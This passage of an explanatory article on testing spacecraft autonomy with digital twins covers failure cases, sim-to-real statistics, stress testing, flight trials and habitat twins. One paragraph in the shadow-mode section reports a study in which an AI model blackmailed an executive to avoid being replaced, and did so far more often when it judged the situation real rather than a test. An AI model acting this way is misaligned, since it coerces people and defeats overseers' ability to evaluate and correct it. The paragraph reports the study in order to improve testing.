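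Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator because the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters. The emulator did not have the correct map either. According to SpaceNews, the documents that defined the controller's connections to the rest of the spacecraft had omitted the requirement for a second map. If the emulator's developers worked from those documents, they would have copied the mistake that the test should have found.

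By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers reran the sequence on it, found the error and sent corrected software to the spacecraft about three hours before landing.

In this case a hardware test caught the fault, but very late. A correct emulator would also have caught it, but its developers would have needed to know about the requirement that everyone else had missed. A run-time monitor would probably have helped little. It might have detected that the module was moving the wrong way, but any correction would have used the same wrong map and fired the wrong thrusters. The discovery also depended on luck, because the clock error prompted the search.

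According to the joint investigation's first findings, included in NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), both defects were detectable before launch, several safeguards missed them, and action from the ground prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases. The investigators made 80 recommendations in their final list, of which 21 were on testing and simulation, according to Via Satellite (2020). These included more tests of hardware and software together. NASA also wanted emulators similar enough to the flight system to reveal such problems.

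Boeing now has to rehearse the whole mission before every Starliner flight, according to Space War's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation*. The first rehearsal ended with a five-day simulation from start to finish. These software rehearsals close the gaps that caused trouble in 2019, but they are a poor way to find faults in hardware that the laboratory models incorrectly. After Starliner's troubled crewed flight in 2024, NASA reported that investigators had found hardware failures, gaps in qualification, and problems with leadership and culture.

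### ispace's crater rim

The Japanese company ispace first tried to land on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander slowed down as planned and reached a vertical position at less than one metre per second, but it was about 5 kilometres too high. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant, and then fell.

The lander estimated its altitude by combining data from motion sensors and a laser rangefinder that measured the distance to the ground. On its way to the landing site, it crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres (ispace, 2023). The rangefinder correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude. The software compared this reading with its own estimate, classified the large difference as a sensor fault and stopped using the rangefinder.

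In the update loop of a digital twin, the weight K sets how far a measurement moves the estimate. The lander's filter does the same, but in effect sets K to zero if the measurement and the estimate differ by more than a threshold. The threshold protects the estimate from a broken sensor. But if the estimate is wrong and the sensor is right, the software discards the information that could correct the estimate, which stays wrong and makes later readings look faulty too. A twin that rejects surprising telemetry in this way would stop correcting its estimate when the error was largest.

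ispace accounts for 3 kilometres of the final 5-kilometre error by the drop at the rim. It does not explain the rest. Some of it may have come from the motion sensors, whose small errors build up over time when no other measurement corrects them.

The company originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but changed the site after its main design review in February 2021. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* dates the change to one month before the December 2022 launch, while *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* dates it to several months before. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the company moved the site to make the mission more beneficial to itself and its customers. SpaceNews reports that he also said the filter was a deliberate protection against sensor failure. The engineering firm Draper wrote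 the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

ispace had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. More runs over a plain would not have helped, even with random variations in the height of the ground, because no plausible variation of a plain contains a 3-kilometre cliff. The simulation needed the right map. Spacecraft in orbit had already measured the Moon's terrain, so a run of the flight software over the real approach to Atlas would very probably have exposed the problem. Of the cases here, this one best supports the people who want to test every plan in a twin, provided that they rebuild the scene whenever the plan changes.

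A hardware test was less likely to expose the error. Engineers could have flown the rangefinder on an aircraft and confirmed that it worked, but it also worked on the Moon. They would have had to connect it to the landing software and fly over an equally sudden drop in the terrain.

The filter was itself a run-time check, so having a monitor does not guarantee safety. A better rule might have triggered a re-check of the altitude estimate when the rangefinder kept giving consistent readings, which a broken sensor is less likely to do. Timing would also have mattered, because a monitor that waited until the estimated altitude reached zero would have left the lander 5 kilometres up with little propellant. At one metre per second, the remaining descent would have taken about 83 minutes.

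A more detailed vehicle model would have helped little in the Starliner and ispace failures, because the tests left out part of the mission, a configuration setting and some of the terrain. Before relying on a passed test, a reviewer should check when the simulation started and stopped, whether its configuration matches the vehicle's and whether its surroundings match the current plan.

### Synthetic and real images

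Learned systems can also fail because of differences that look trivial to a person. A neural network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images may rely on details of texture or shadow that the simulator does not reproduce. In the notation above, the camera model's error δ then hardly changes how the picture looks but greatly changes the network's answer.

A widely used test of this problem is SPEED+, a dataset that Stanford University and the European Space Agency released in 2021. It contains about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite for training and nearly 10,000 laboratory photographs of a physical model for testing. Networks trained only on the synthetic images made much larger errors on the photographs than on synthetic ones. Researchers have since reduced the gap, partly by varying textures and lighting at random during training, so that a network depends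 less on how one simulator renders a satellite.

In the Stanford tests described earlier, the average position error almost tripled with a real camera, which shows that the gap between simulated and real images still mattered in 2025. This result is better evidence about safety than a score on separate photographs, because the navigation software was using the estimates to steer a simulated spacecraft. But laboratory photographs are still a substitute for images taken in orbit, so a team whose network is accurate in the laboratory has to extrapolate to a satellite with damaged insulation or unfamiliar glare.

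### Wheel slip on Mars

For rovers, a large source of model error is the contact between wheels and ground. Perseverance's onboard navigation builds a height map from stereo images and avoids steep slopes and large rocks, but the shape of the ground alone does not show how firmly it will support a wheel.

Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, assembled data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, with 45 kilometres of routes and 43,000 images. The rover measures slip by comparing two estimates of its own position:

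S = ‖p_wo − p_vo‖ / d_wo

Here p_wo is the position calculated from wheel rotation, p_vo is the position calculated from camera images, and d_wo is the distance calculated from wheel rotation. If the wheels turn enough to move the rover one metre forwards but the images show it moved 0.7 metres, the slip is 0.3. The rover reached that level on a dune on sol 1327.

High slip is rare in the data, mainly because human drivers and the onboard software tried to avoid ground where it was likely. The data therefore contains little evidence about the conditions that could trap the rover, and an ordinary statistical model trained on it would mostly learn to predict low slip. To address this, Chiu and colleagues trained a network to rank patches of ground by how much the rover slipped on them, and treated rocks and sand ripples that the rover had avoided as examples of bad terrain.

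From a camera image, the finished system estimates a low, a middle and a high value for slip at each point, q10, q50 and q90. It then calculates a hazard score:

score = max(q90 − q10, q50)

If the three values for a sand ripple are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.3, the middle estimate. If the values for an unfamiliar surface are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.45, the middle estimate is low, but the score is 0.43, the width of the range. The rover would therefore treat the unfamiliar ground as more hazardous than the ripple. This is sensible outside the validation domain, as long as the network's range widens on ground unlike its training data.

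On 35 sols held out for testing, the system ranked a hazardous point above a safe one about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. It detected about 70% of the hazardous points, and about 16% of its warnings were false. Apart from protruding rocks, the team defined "unsafe" as ground with slip above the 90th percentile, but Perseverance had driven over that high-slip ground and carried on. The test therefore measures how well the system ranks ground by slip where the rover could cope, and it is weaker evidence about ground that would stop the rover.

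Chiu and colleagues also removed the training step that linked images to the rover's tilt, suspension and other motion data, and the correlation between predicted and actual slip rankings fell from 0.72 to 0.32. They conclude that images alone are not enough to predict slip. But their finished system predicts slip from images alone, so the experiment shows more directly that motion data are valuable during training. A planner or twin that has learned only what Martian ground looks like lacks important information about how a rover moves on it.

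The team also tested the system on a rover on Earth with a mobility base like Perseverance's. The rover planned its way around several boulders, even though the network had trained only on Martian driving data. Most of these tests were on flat ground with large rocks as obstacles, so they did little to test the slip predictions.

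## How much simulated runs can prove about a learned system

The rover in those tests steered around several boulders, but that alone doesn't establish that it would avoid the next hundred. The strength of the statistical evidence depends on how many trials the team ran and how closely they resembled the mission. A digital twin can run thousands of trials overnight, but those trials still need to resemble the mission.

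### One plan or the system that wrote it

A team that uses the digital twin to check every plan doesn't need to know how often the planner makes mistakes. If the team wants to check fewer plans, it needs to know how often the planner will make mistakes in plans it hasn't written yet.

A neural network that steers a satellite may issue a new command every second, and nobody on the ground can check each command before the satellite acts on it. Engineers therefore have to find out in advance how often the network fails, or limit the damage with a run-time monitor.

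As evidence about a learned system, one simulated run counts as one trial, however much data it produces. JPL's engineers checked 500,000 telemetry variables before Perseverance's AI-planned drives, but those variables described only two drives, and many depended on the same assumptions. Repeating a simulated drive a hundred times with different wheel slip would show how robust that drive is, but all hundred runs would still test a single example of the planner's work.

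### The limit from a clean record

Suppose a system fails in any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is:

P(no failure) = (1 − p)^n

If p were large, a clean record would be surprising. Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

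The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total.

By the exact formula, two drives without a failure rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence. Mistaking the 500,000 variables for trials would give a limit of six in a million. None of the first 257 plans under Perseverance's older onboard planner forced the mission to abandon the software, which would give a limit of about 1.2% per plan if the plans were independent.

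Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 drives gives a 39% chance of at least one failure over 500 drives.

### Adding the twin's error

So far the limit applies only to the world in which the runs took place. Let ε be the largest difference between the twin and reality in the probability of any outcome, for the same system and the same mix of conditions. The real failure rate can then exceed the simulated one by at most ε, and after n clean simulated runs:

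p_real ≤ p_sim + ε ≤ 3/n + ε

With an ε of 0.02, the limits at 95% confidence are:

| Clean simulated runs | Limit on the failure rate in the twin | Limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 4% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

After a few thousand runs, further simulation hardly changes the upper limit on the failure rate, and no number of runs brings it below 2%. About 150 failure-free trials on real hardware would give a 2% limit without any simulation, provided the hardware and its surroundings matched the mission.

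The formula's caution is justified. If the sand gives way on one drive in 50 but the twin always simulates firm ground, a planner could complete three million simulated drives and still get stuck on 2% of the real ones.

A good twin may have a much smaller ε. If ε were 0.0005, 6,000 clean simulated runs would be enough to show a real failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but someone would first have to establish that value. The most direct way is to repeat real trials in the twin and count how often one version succeeds and the other fails. By the rule of three, 150 matched pairs without a disagreement would put ε for this kind of failure below 2%. However, if all the simulated runs in those pairs were clean, the 150 real trials were too, so they would give the 2% limit on their own and the 3,000 extra simulated runs would add nothing. Combining two statements that each have 95% confidence also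 guarantees only 90% confidence in the pair.

Engineers can learn more from the twin by measuring how far its predictions are off, not just whether the two versions agree on a pass. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) estimates the gap between simulated and real motion from samples, adds random disturbances of that size to the simulator, and tests controllers in the harsher version. Its example is a four-legged robot. The paper claims only that passing increases confidence that a controller will perform similarly on hardware, which is about as much as a gap estimated from samples can support.

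*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) presents a newer method that lets the size of the gap vary with the system's state and command. Its limit on the gap holds with a stated probability. More samples tighten the limit, and they are easy to get because a simulator can produce them in parallel. For spacecraft, relying on simulator samples is a weakness, because the limit then covers only the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, not the gap between that simulator and the vehicle.

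Simulated runs are more useful when failures are fairly common. For this case, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to produce valid confidence intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones. Suppose a controller fails in 5% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 matched pairs of real and simulated runs, the real vehicle fails three times when the twin succeeds, and the reverse never happens. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 8%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the team had only the 100 real trials and eight of them failed, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. The simulated runs therefore save some hardware time, but the 100 real trials still account for nearly all the remaining uncertainty.

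### What the limit assumes

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the ways to misuse it are in the assumptions:

- The runs are independent. If 3,000 runs use only 30 terrain maps and failures depend mainly on the map, the useful number is closer to 30, and the limit rises to about 10%.
- The test conditions occur as often as they will on the mission. A set of runs with few dust storms says little about a dusty season.
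- The system stays the same. Retraining a network, or moving a planner to a new version of a language model, starts the count again.
- Engineers have not tuned the system on the test cases. If they fix each failure and rerun the same cases until all of them pass, the clean record is no longer a fresh sample.
- The twin includes the parts and the physics that could cause a failure.
- The value of ε applies to the mission's conditions, including those outside the validation domain.

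The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because a twin can be wrong about every emergency and still have an ε of 0.02 for the whole mix of conditions if emergencies are rare enough.

### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to look for rare failures. Suppose a docking controller fails only when three conditions coincide: glare in the camera (one approach in 100), a weak thruster (one in 50) and a wrong estimate of the spacecraft's mass (one in 20). If the conditions are independent, all three occur together once in 100,000 approaches. A team would need about 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

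*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes the same complaint about testing cars. Adaptive stress testing replaces random draws with a search:

1. The simulator starts from a chosen state.
2. At each step, a search algorithm picks the disturbances, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind.
3. The simulator applies them, and the system under test responds.
4. The algorithm receives a reward if the run ends in failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely.
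5. It repeats the process and learns which disturbances lead to likely failures.

In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the search solves:

maximise P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here, s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance, and E is the set of failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system. The search needs no access to the system's internal workings, which suits neural networks. A variant looks for cases where one version of a system fails and another does not, so a team could use it to look for new failures after retraining a network.

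Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They found more varied failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Searches also take a lot of computing time, because they need many runs and detailed simulators are slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduced the number of steps in the detailed simulator by starting from failures found in a simpler one.

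A search gives examples of failures, but not their overall rate. Importance sampling estimates the rate by making rare conditions common and then correcting for it:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(x_i), summed over the runs that failed, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

In this formula, p(x) is the probability of the conditions x on the mission, and q(x) is their probability in the test. If the team simulates glare, a weak thruster and a wrong mass each in half of the runs, one run in eight will combine all three and fail. Each failure then has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.02/0.5) × (0.05/0.5), or 0.00008. One eighth of that is 0.00001, the correct rate of one in 100,000. With 800 runs, the team would see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Random testing would need ten million runs for the same precision.

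Neither method removes the limit set by ε. "Most likely" means most likely according to the simulator, and no weighting can account for a condition that the simulator never produces. If ε is 0.02, a simulated failure rate of one in 100,000 shows only that the real rate is no more than about 2%. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because the algorithm may have missed the conditions that cause them. Finding a failure is much more useful, because engineers can reproduce it on a testbed and learn whether the controller or the simulator was at fault.

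### Training and testing in the same twin

Engineers often test a learned controller in the same simulator they used to train it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever behaviour works in the simulation, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. If the simulated thrusters respond instantly, a network may learn to fire them in rapid alternation. A real thruster with a short delay would push the spacecraft the wrong way for part of each cycle. Tests in the same simulator would never reveal this problem, because they also leave out the delay.

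A docking study from Stanford University illustrates how a headline figure from one simulator can fall far short of supporting a safety claim. In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded runs to predict the next sensor readings. A planner uses it like a small twin. It tries 128 variations of the next 64 commands in the world model, combines them with more weight on those with better predicted results, carries out eight commands and plans again. The simulated vehicle resembles SpaceX's Dragon capsule and heads for one of eight ports on the International Space Station.

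The paper's summary reports 53% docking success, compared with 29% for a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But a run counts as a success in this comparison if the capsule comes within one metre of the port without touching the station. (The description of the method gives half a metre, but the results use one.) Actual docking in the simulator requires a distance of at most 0.1 metres, low speed, correct alignment and almost no rotation. Each method made 50 attempts per port:

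| Result | World-model planner | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m without contact, all eight ports | 53% | 29% |
| Within 1 m without contact, three ports absent from the training data | 40% | 17% |
| Within 1 m, slow, aligned and steady, five training ports | 13% | 36% |
| Within 0.1 m, slow, aligned and steady, five training ports | 3% | 11% |
| Collision with the station, five training ports | 39% | 35% |
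| Collision with the station, three new ports | 60% | 36% |

The world-model planner did worse by the stricter standard. It also hit the station in about 47% of all runs, so every run either came within a metre or ended in a collision. The other controller's collision rate was lower partly because it often flew away, leaving the area in 88% of attempts at two of the new ports. Eddy and colleagues attribute much of the gap to tuning, which may be right but which they have not yet shown. They spent far more effort on the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning than on the planner's objective.

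The three new ports test whether the planner can handle a new destination, and it did so better than its rival. They do not test new physics, because the same simulator, with the same thrusters and noise-free camera images, produced both the training data and the evaluation. Simulated runs can justify rejecting a system much more easily than approving one. Here, a reviewer could reject the planner on its collision rate alone, without considering ε. With an ε of 0.02, a simulated collision rate of 47% would still mean a real rate of at least 45%.

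The study also used the world model as an alarm. When a second capsule that had never appeared in training was docked at the station, the model's predictions matched the camera images less well, and a threshold on this mismatch correctly classified 44 of 45 approaches (98%). The team set the threshold on 25 normal approaches, and if the evaluation used the same 25, the figure somewhat overstates the alarm's accuracy. Such an alarm is promising because it reacts to unfamiliar surroundings without a list of everything that could go wrong, but so far the planner does not slow down or retreat when the alarm goes off.

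### Astrobee on the space station

Testing in a second simulator written by other people removes some of the shared error. The US Naval Research Laboratory did this with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to fly inside the space station. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network in 10,000 parallel copies of an NVIDIA simulator. They then tested it in NASA's own Astrobee simulator and on a real robot that floats on air over a granite table, before using it on the station.

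In the simulator where it had trained, the network reached its target position and orientation in about 92% of cases, within generous tolerances of 10 centimetres and 20 degrees. Another network, whose training tasks did not get gradually harder, succeeded in only about 10%. Testing in the training simulator can still be useful, because here it ruled out a bad controller before anyone spent time on hardware.

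*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight on 27 May 2025. In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and tried to dock. The first attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a preset threshold, the software handed control to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded while the station was out of contact with the ground.

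Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot misjudged its position, but they could not determine the cause from the data. Seven of eight manoeuvres succeeded, which is close to the simulated rate. But one failure in eight is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 47%, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. In the undocking manoeuvre, the network slightly overshot the half-metre target in NASA's simulator and undershot it in orbit. Both results were within tolerance, but the simulated error was in the wrong direction. The learned controller also performed worse than the standard one in these comparisons. Its developers present it as a proof of concept and hope that training on many variations will help with harder tasks.

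Stewart and colleagues write that they believe their other simulation results would also have held up on the station if there had been time to test them. One of those results is a 95% success rate for a network that never ran on any hardware, and a seven-minute flight of a different network is not enough to support their belief.

### InnoCube in orbit

The University of Würzburg's test on the InnoCube satellite provides better data, because the team simulated the same manoeuvres that it flew. InnoCube weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns using three reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) trained a network entirely in simulation to control the wheels, and first used it in orbit on 30 October 2025. They describe this as the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller.

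The network receives 39 numbers every second, including the pointing error, rotation rate and wheel speeds. To train the network to tolerate errors in the model, the team varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% on each axis, made the sensor noise 20% larger than in chamber tests, and varied how well the satellite cancelled its own magnetism. In December 2025 the network carried out two series of turns. The team counted a turn as complete once the pointing error had stayed below one degree on all axes for 15 seconds.

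| Test | In simulation | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube, seven turns, six of them identical | Settled in 14 to 38 seconds | Settled in 44 to 96 seconds |
| InnoCube, six different turns | Settled in 26 to 96 seconds | Settled in 52 to 124 seconds |
| InnoCube, pointing error after settling | Below 1 degree | Below 1 degree |
| Astrobee, manoeuvres completed | About 92%, in the training simulator | 7 of 8 |
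| Astrobee, undocking by half a metre | Slight overshoot | Undershoot, within tolerance |

The simulation predicted the final accuracy correctly but greatly underestimated the time. The six identical turns took an average of 69 seconds in orbit but 37 in simulation. If a mission had required the satellite to settle within 40 seconds, all seven simulated turns in the first series would have passed and all seven real ones would have failed. ε would then be close to 1 for that requirement, although it might be small for a requirement about final accuracy. A team therefore cannot measure ε once for a twin and reuse it for every requirement.

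The reaction wheels caused much of the delay. After being switched on, each wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds. At low speeds, the wheels sometimes failed to respond, and the measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the actual speed had not changed. Djebko and colleagues deliberately left these faults out of the simulation to see whether the network could cope with surprises. It did, which is evidence that varied training can make a controller tolerate faults that nobody modelled.

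InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that determines a spacecraft's orientation from the stars, and the experiment relied on gyroscopes alone. The "below 1 degree" figure is therefore the satellite's own estimate, which would not have revealed a slow drift in the gyroscopes. Even if the 13 turns in the two series were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 21%. InnoCube's standard controller settled within one degree in just five of the 13, but the comparison is hardly fair because its designers had tuned it for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees.

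The network has three layers of 64 neurons, the same size as the attitude controller for which verification tools produced a proof within seconds. Djebko and colleagues name formal verification as a subject for further research, and it is a realistic next step for a network this small.

### Running in the shadows first

In shadow mode, new software runs on a real spacecraft and receives real telemetry but does not control anything. Engineers compare its decisions with what the operators or the existing software did. The sensor noise, delays and ageing are real, so this removes much of the simulation error without putting the vehicle at risk.

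AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, plans to run its autonomy software, Solo, in shadow mode on the DeepSpace-2 spacecraft, due to launch in late 2026. Solo will then take control of a mission called Autonomy-1 in early 2027, which is meant to need no commands from the ground after it separates from the rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). As of 23 September 2026, neither mission had launched, so Solo had no record in space to judge.

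Shadow mode cannot show what happens after the software's own decisions. Suppose the software would point the solar panels slightly away from the Sun every morning. The operators point them correctly, so the software starts each day with a full battery and its mistake looks harmless. If it were in control, it would start the second day with less charge and the third with less still. Time is also limited, because AstroForge's schedule leaves little more than a hundred days between the two missions. A hundred days without a serious disagreement would at best put the upper limit on the rate of such disagreements at 3% per day.

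Shadow mode may also help with a problem peculiar to advanced AI models, some of which behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model does this, its clean test runs are not a representative sample of its behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) measured this difference in an invented office scenario in which the company's Claude Opus 4 model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in an evaluation. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference. There appears to be no published study of this effect in a spacecraft's twin. InnoCube's network receives only 39 numbers and has no concept of a test, but a language model that plans drives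 may read file names, dates and notes that differ between a rehearsal and real operations. A team could give the model identical material in both cases and compare the plans.

### What current guidance asks for

The main European document is the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry. The organisation's handbooks are advisory. InnoCube's developers followed two of the handbook's proposals. They analysed how the satellite could fail and how serious each failure would be, and built what the handbook calls a safety cage, a form of run-time assurance.

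The safety analysis for InnoCube identified fast rotation as the main danger, because it could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. The cage therefore limited the speed and torque of the wheels and switched off the network if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second. No experiment triggered this shutoff. The cage also ended every experiment after 15 minutes. Switching off was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. This is a sensible way to fly a network with a short record, but only where stopping is safe, because a failure rate of several per cent is acceptable when each failure means losing one experiment.

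NASA's guidance deals more with the evidence for the model. Its standard for models and simulations leaves the acceptance criteria to each programme, so a programme that wanted to justify a learned controller with simulated runs would have to set its own number of runs and its own limits on failure rate and model error.

In *Automation of Mission Operations & Testing with Digital Twins*, Brown, Cutright and colleagues (2025) present NOS3, NASA's open-source simulator for small satellites. It runs NASA's standard flight software and lets developers add machine learning to it. Brown and colleagues argue that a team may need simulated ground software, power, attitude control, clocks and sensor data before it can begin to test a learning algorithm on board. They give no rule for how many tests are enough.

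NASA requires that every Astrobee experiment and software change be verified on the granite table before it runs on the station. The Naval Research Laboratory's network passed that check and then failed its first docking in orbit. On the table, the robot can slide in two directions and turn about one axis, which is half the degrees of freedom it has in space.

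## Whether a twin of a habitat can stay accurate far from Earth

Engineers can test Astrobee on a granite table, but no laboratory can reproduce a crewed base on the Moon or Mars. A habitat's twin would have to stay accurate for years while people live in the habitat and its equipment ages, and engineers would have no second habitat in the same condition to check the twin against.

### Air, heat, power and people

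Like a rover, a habitat has parts that affect one another, but it also has breathable air, recycled water and people. In *A Simulation Based Investigation of High Latency Space Systems Operations*, Li, Crues and colleagues therefore model the crew's metabolism alongside life support, power and cooling.

Suppose four people live in 100 cubic metres of air at sea-level pressure, and each breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If the equipment that removes it fails, the concentration rises from 0.3% to 1% in about seven and a half hours. If the crew spend that time on hard repair work and breathe out twice as much, the same rise takes less than four hours, a difference that a model of the equipment alone cannot predict.

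*HabSim* (Vaccino, Lund and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fire in a lunar habitat. Within 50 seconds, the air in the burning half is too hot for the crew. The heat makes a fan and a compressor less efficient, so they draw more power. Ten minutes after the fire starts, heat reaching the other half cuts the efficiency of the batteries by 60%. Separate models of the fire, the cooling and the batteries would miss this chain of effects.

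Faults also develop at very different speeds. A fire spreads in minutes, carbon dioxide builds up over hours, and a filter may take months to clog. HabSim therefore gives each subsystem its own time step. It also saves computing time by replacing some of the physics with damage levels from 1 to 5. A battery is at level 1 up to 30°C and at level 4 just above it, so an error of a fraction of a degree can make the model classify a healthy battery as badly degraded. Vaccino and colleagues concede that the model does not represent such transitions accurately. It is still acceptable for comparing designs, its intended purpose, but not for telling a crew how many minutes of power they have left.

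### Why the twin has to run aboard

The International Space Station has automatic alarms, but experts on Earth do most of the monitoring. They interpret the telemetry, estimate how long equipment will last and recommend repairs (George, 2023, *Deep-Space Habitat Autonomy Supported by Hierarchical Digital Twin Architecture*). *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 85 specialists are available, with about 660 years of console experience between them. It counts 33 urgent, unexpected incidents of unknown origin on the station between 2001 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a two-and-a-half-year Mars mission would have about four. A new habitat might have more, because the station had more in its early years.

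A question and answer between Mars and Earth can take over 40 minutes, and about every two years the Sun blocks communication for two weeks. Bandwidth is also limited, and a hundred vibration sensors, each taking 1,000 16-bit readings a second, would use 1.6 megabits per second of it. The twin therefore has to run aboard, along with any AI system that uses it to diagnose faults or propose repairs.

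Parisi and colleagues expect the ground team to keep handling any problem slow enough to allow an exchange of messages, such as the clogging filter. The onboard twin would matter most in fast emergencies, for which engineers have the least data. If its model is wrong, the few crew members already dealing with the emergency have to notice the error. Parisi and colleagues found no study in which a crew had to respond to an equipment fault under the longest communication delay at Mars.

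### A thermal twin after a meteorite strike

The most detailed test of a habitat twin so far is in *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues, 2026). It considers a lunar habitat at night, insulated by a layer of regolith, the loose soil that covers the Moon. A meteorite thins part of the layer, and the inside gradually cools. The twin has to work out from the indoor temperatures which of nine wall panels have lost insulation, how much they have lost and when.

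The model treats heat like electric current flowing through a network of resistors and capacitors. For the inner surface behind each panel, it calculates:

dT/dt = f_intact + I × (f_damaged − f_intact)

T is the temperature, and the two f terms are the rates at which it would change with intact and damaged insulation. The switch I is 1 if the insulation has become thinner and the strike falls within the period covered by the data, and 0 otherwise. The twin can therefore change from one model to the other without an expert choosing between them.

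Thermometers measure the air and the inner surfaces behind panels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but there are none behind panels 2, 4, 6 and 8. The twin updates its estimate in batches:

1. It starts from the assumption that strikes are rare. The chosen settings give each panel at most about a 14% chance of damage before any data arrive.
2. It takes three readings from each sensor, then six, nine and twelve. After that, it always uses the latest twelve.
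3. A sampling program tries thousands of combinations of damage and strike time, and favours those that explain the readings well.
4. The program keeps 750 samples. If 600 of them have damage behind panels 7 and 9 only, the twin gives that pattern a probability of 80%.
5. The twin runs the samples forward to estimate the "time to critical", which in this study is the time left before an inner surface cools to −1°C.

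### How the team tested it

The test ran on HARSH, a scaled, part-physical testbed that Purdue University built because extreme lunar conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, according to *NASA visits Purdue to discuss extra-terrestrial habitats*. The wall panels, the air-filled bladder inside them and the thermometers are real, while software simulates the outside of the habitat, including the regolith and the meteorite strike. A computer calculates how cold the damaged layer would become, and chilled fluid flowing through plates on most of the panels cools the hardware to match.

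Before the test, the team calibrated the model of the physical parts. They varied the plates' temperature between −55 and 40°C for nearly 12 hours and estimated 98 values from the first 60% of the data they kept. The model then predicted the remaining 40% well wherever there was a sensor to check it.

The table compares the part-physical test with earlier tests in simulation alone. The percentages follow from the damage patterns that Manikkan and colleagues report.

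| Test | Damaged panels | Damaged panels without a sensor | Damage found | Panels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3, 5, 7 | None | 3, 5, 7 | 100% |
| Simulation | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 3, 7 | 89% |
| Simulation | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 7 | 78% |
| Simulation, air temperature only | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | None | 67% |
| Part-physical | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 7, 9 | 89% |

The twin's accuracy was 89%, but it missed one of the three damaged panels. With only the air temperature, it missed all the damage and still classified two-thirds of the panels correctly. Its confidence was also misleading. In the second simulated test, it gave a 74% probability to a pattern that wrongly showed panel 5 as intact. The twin starts by assuming that nothing has hit the panels, and it tends to keep that assumption for any panel without a sensor. A display for the crew should mark such a panel as "unknown",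 so that someone checks it with a handheld thermometer.

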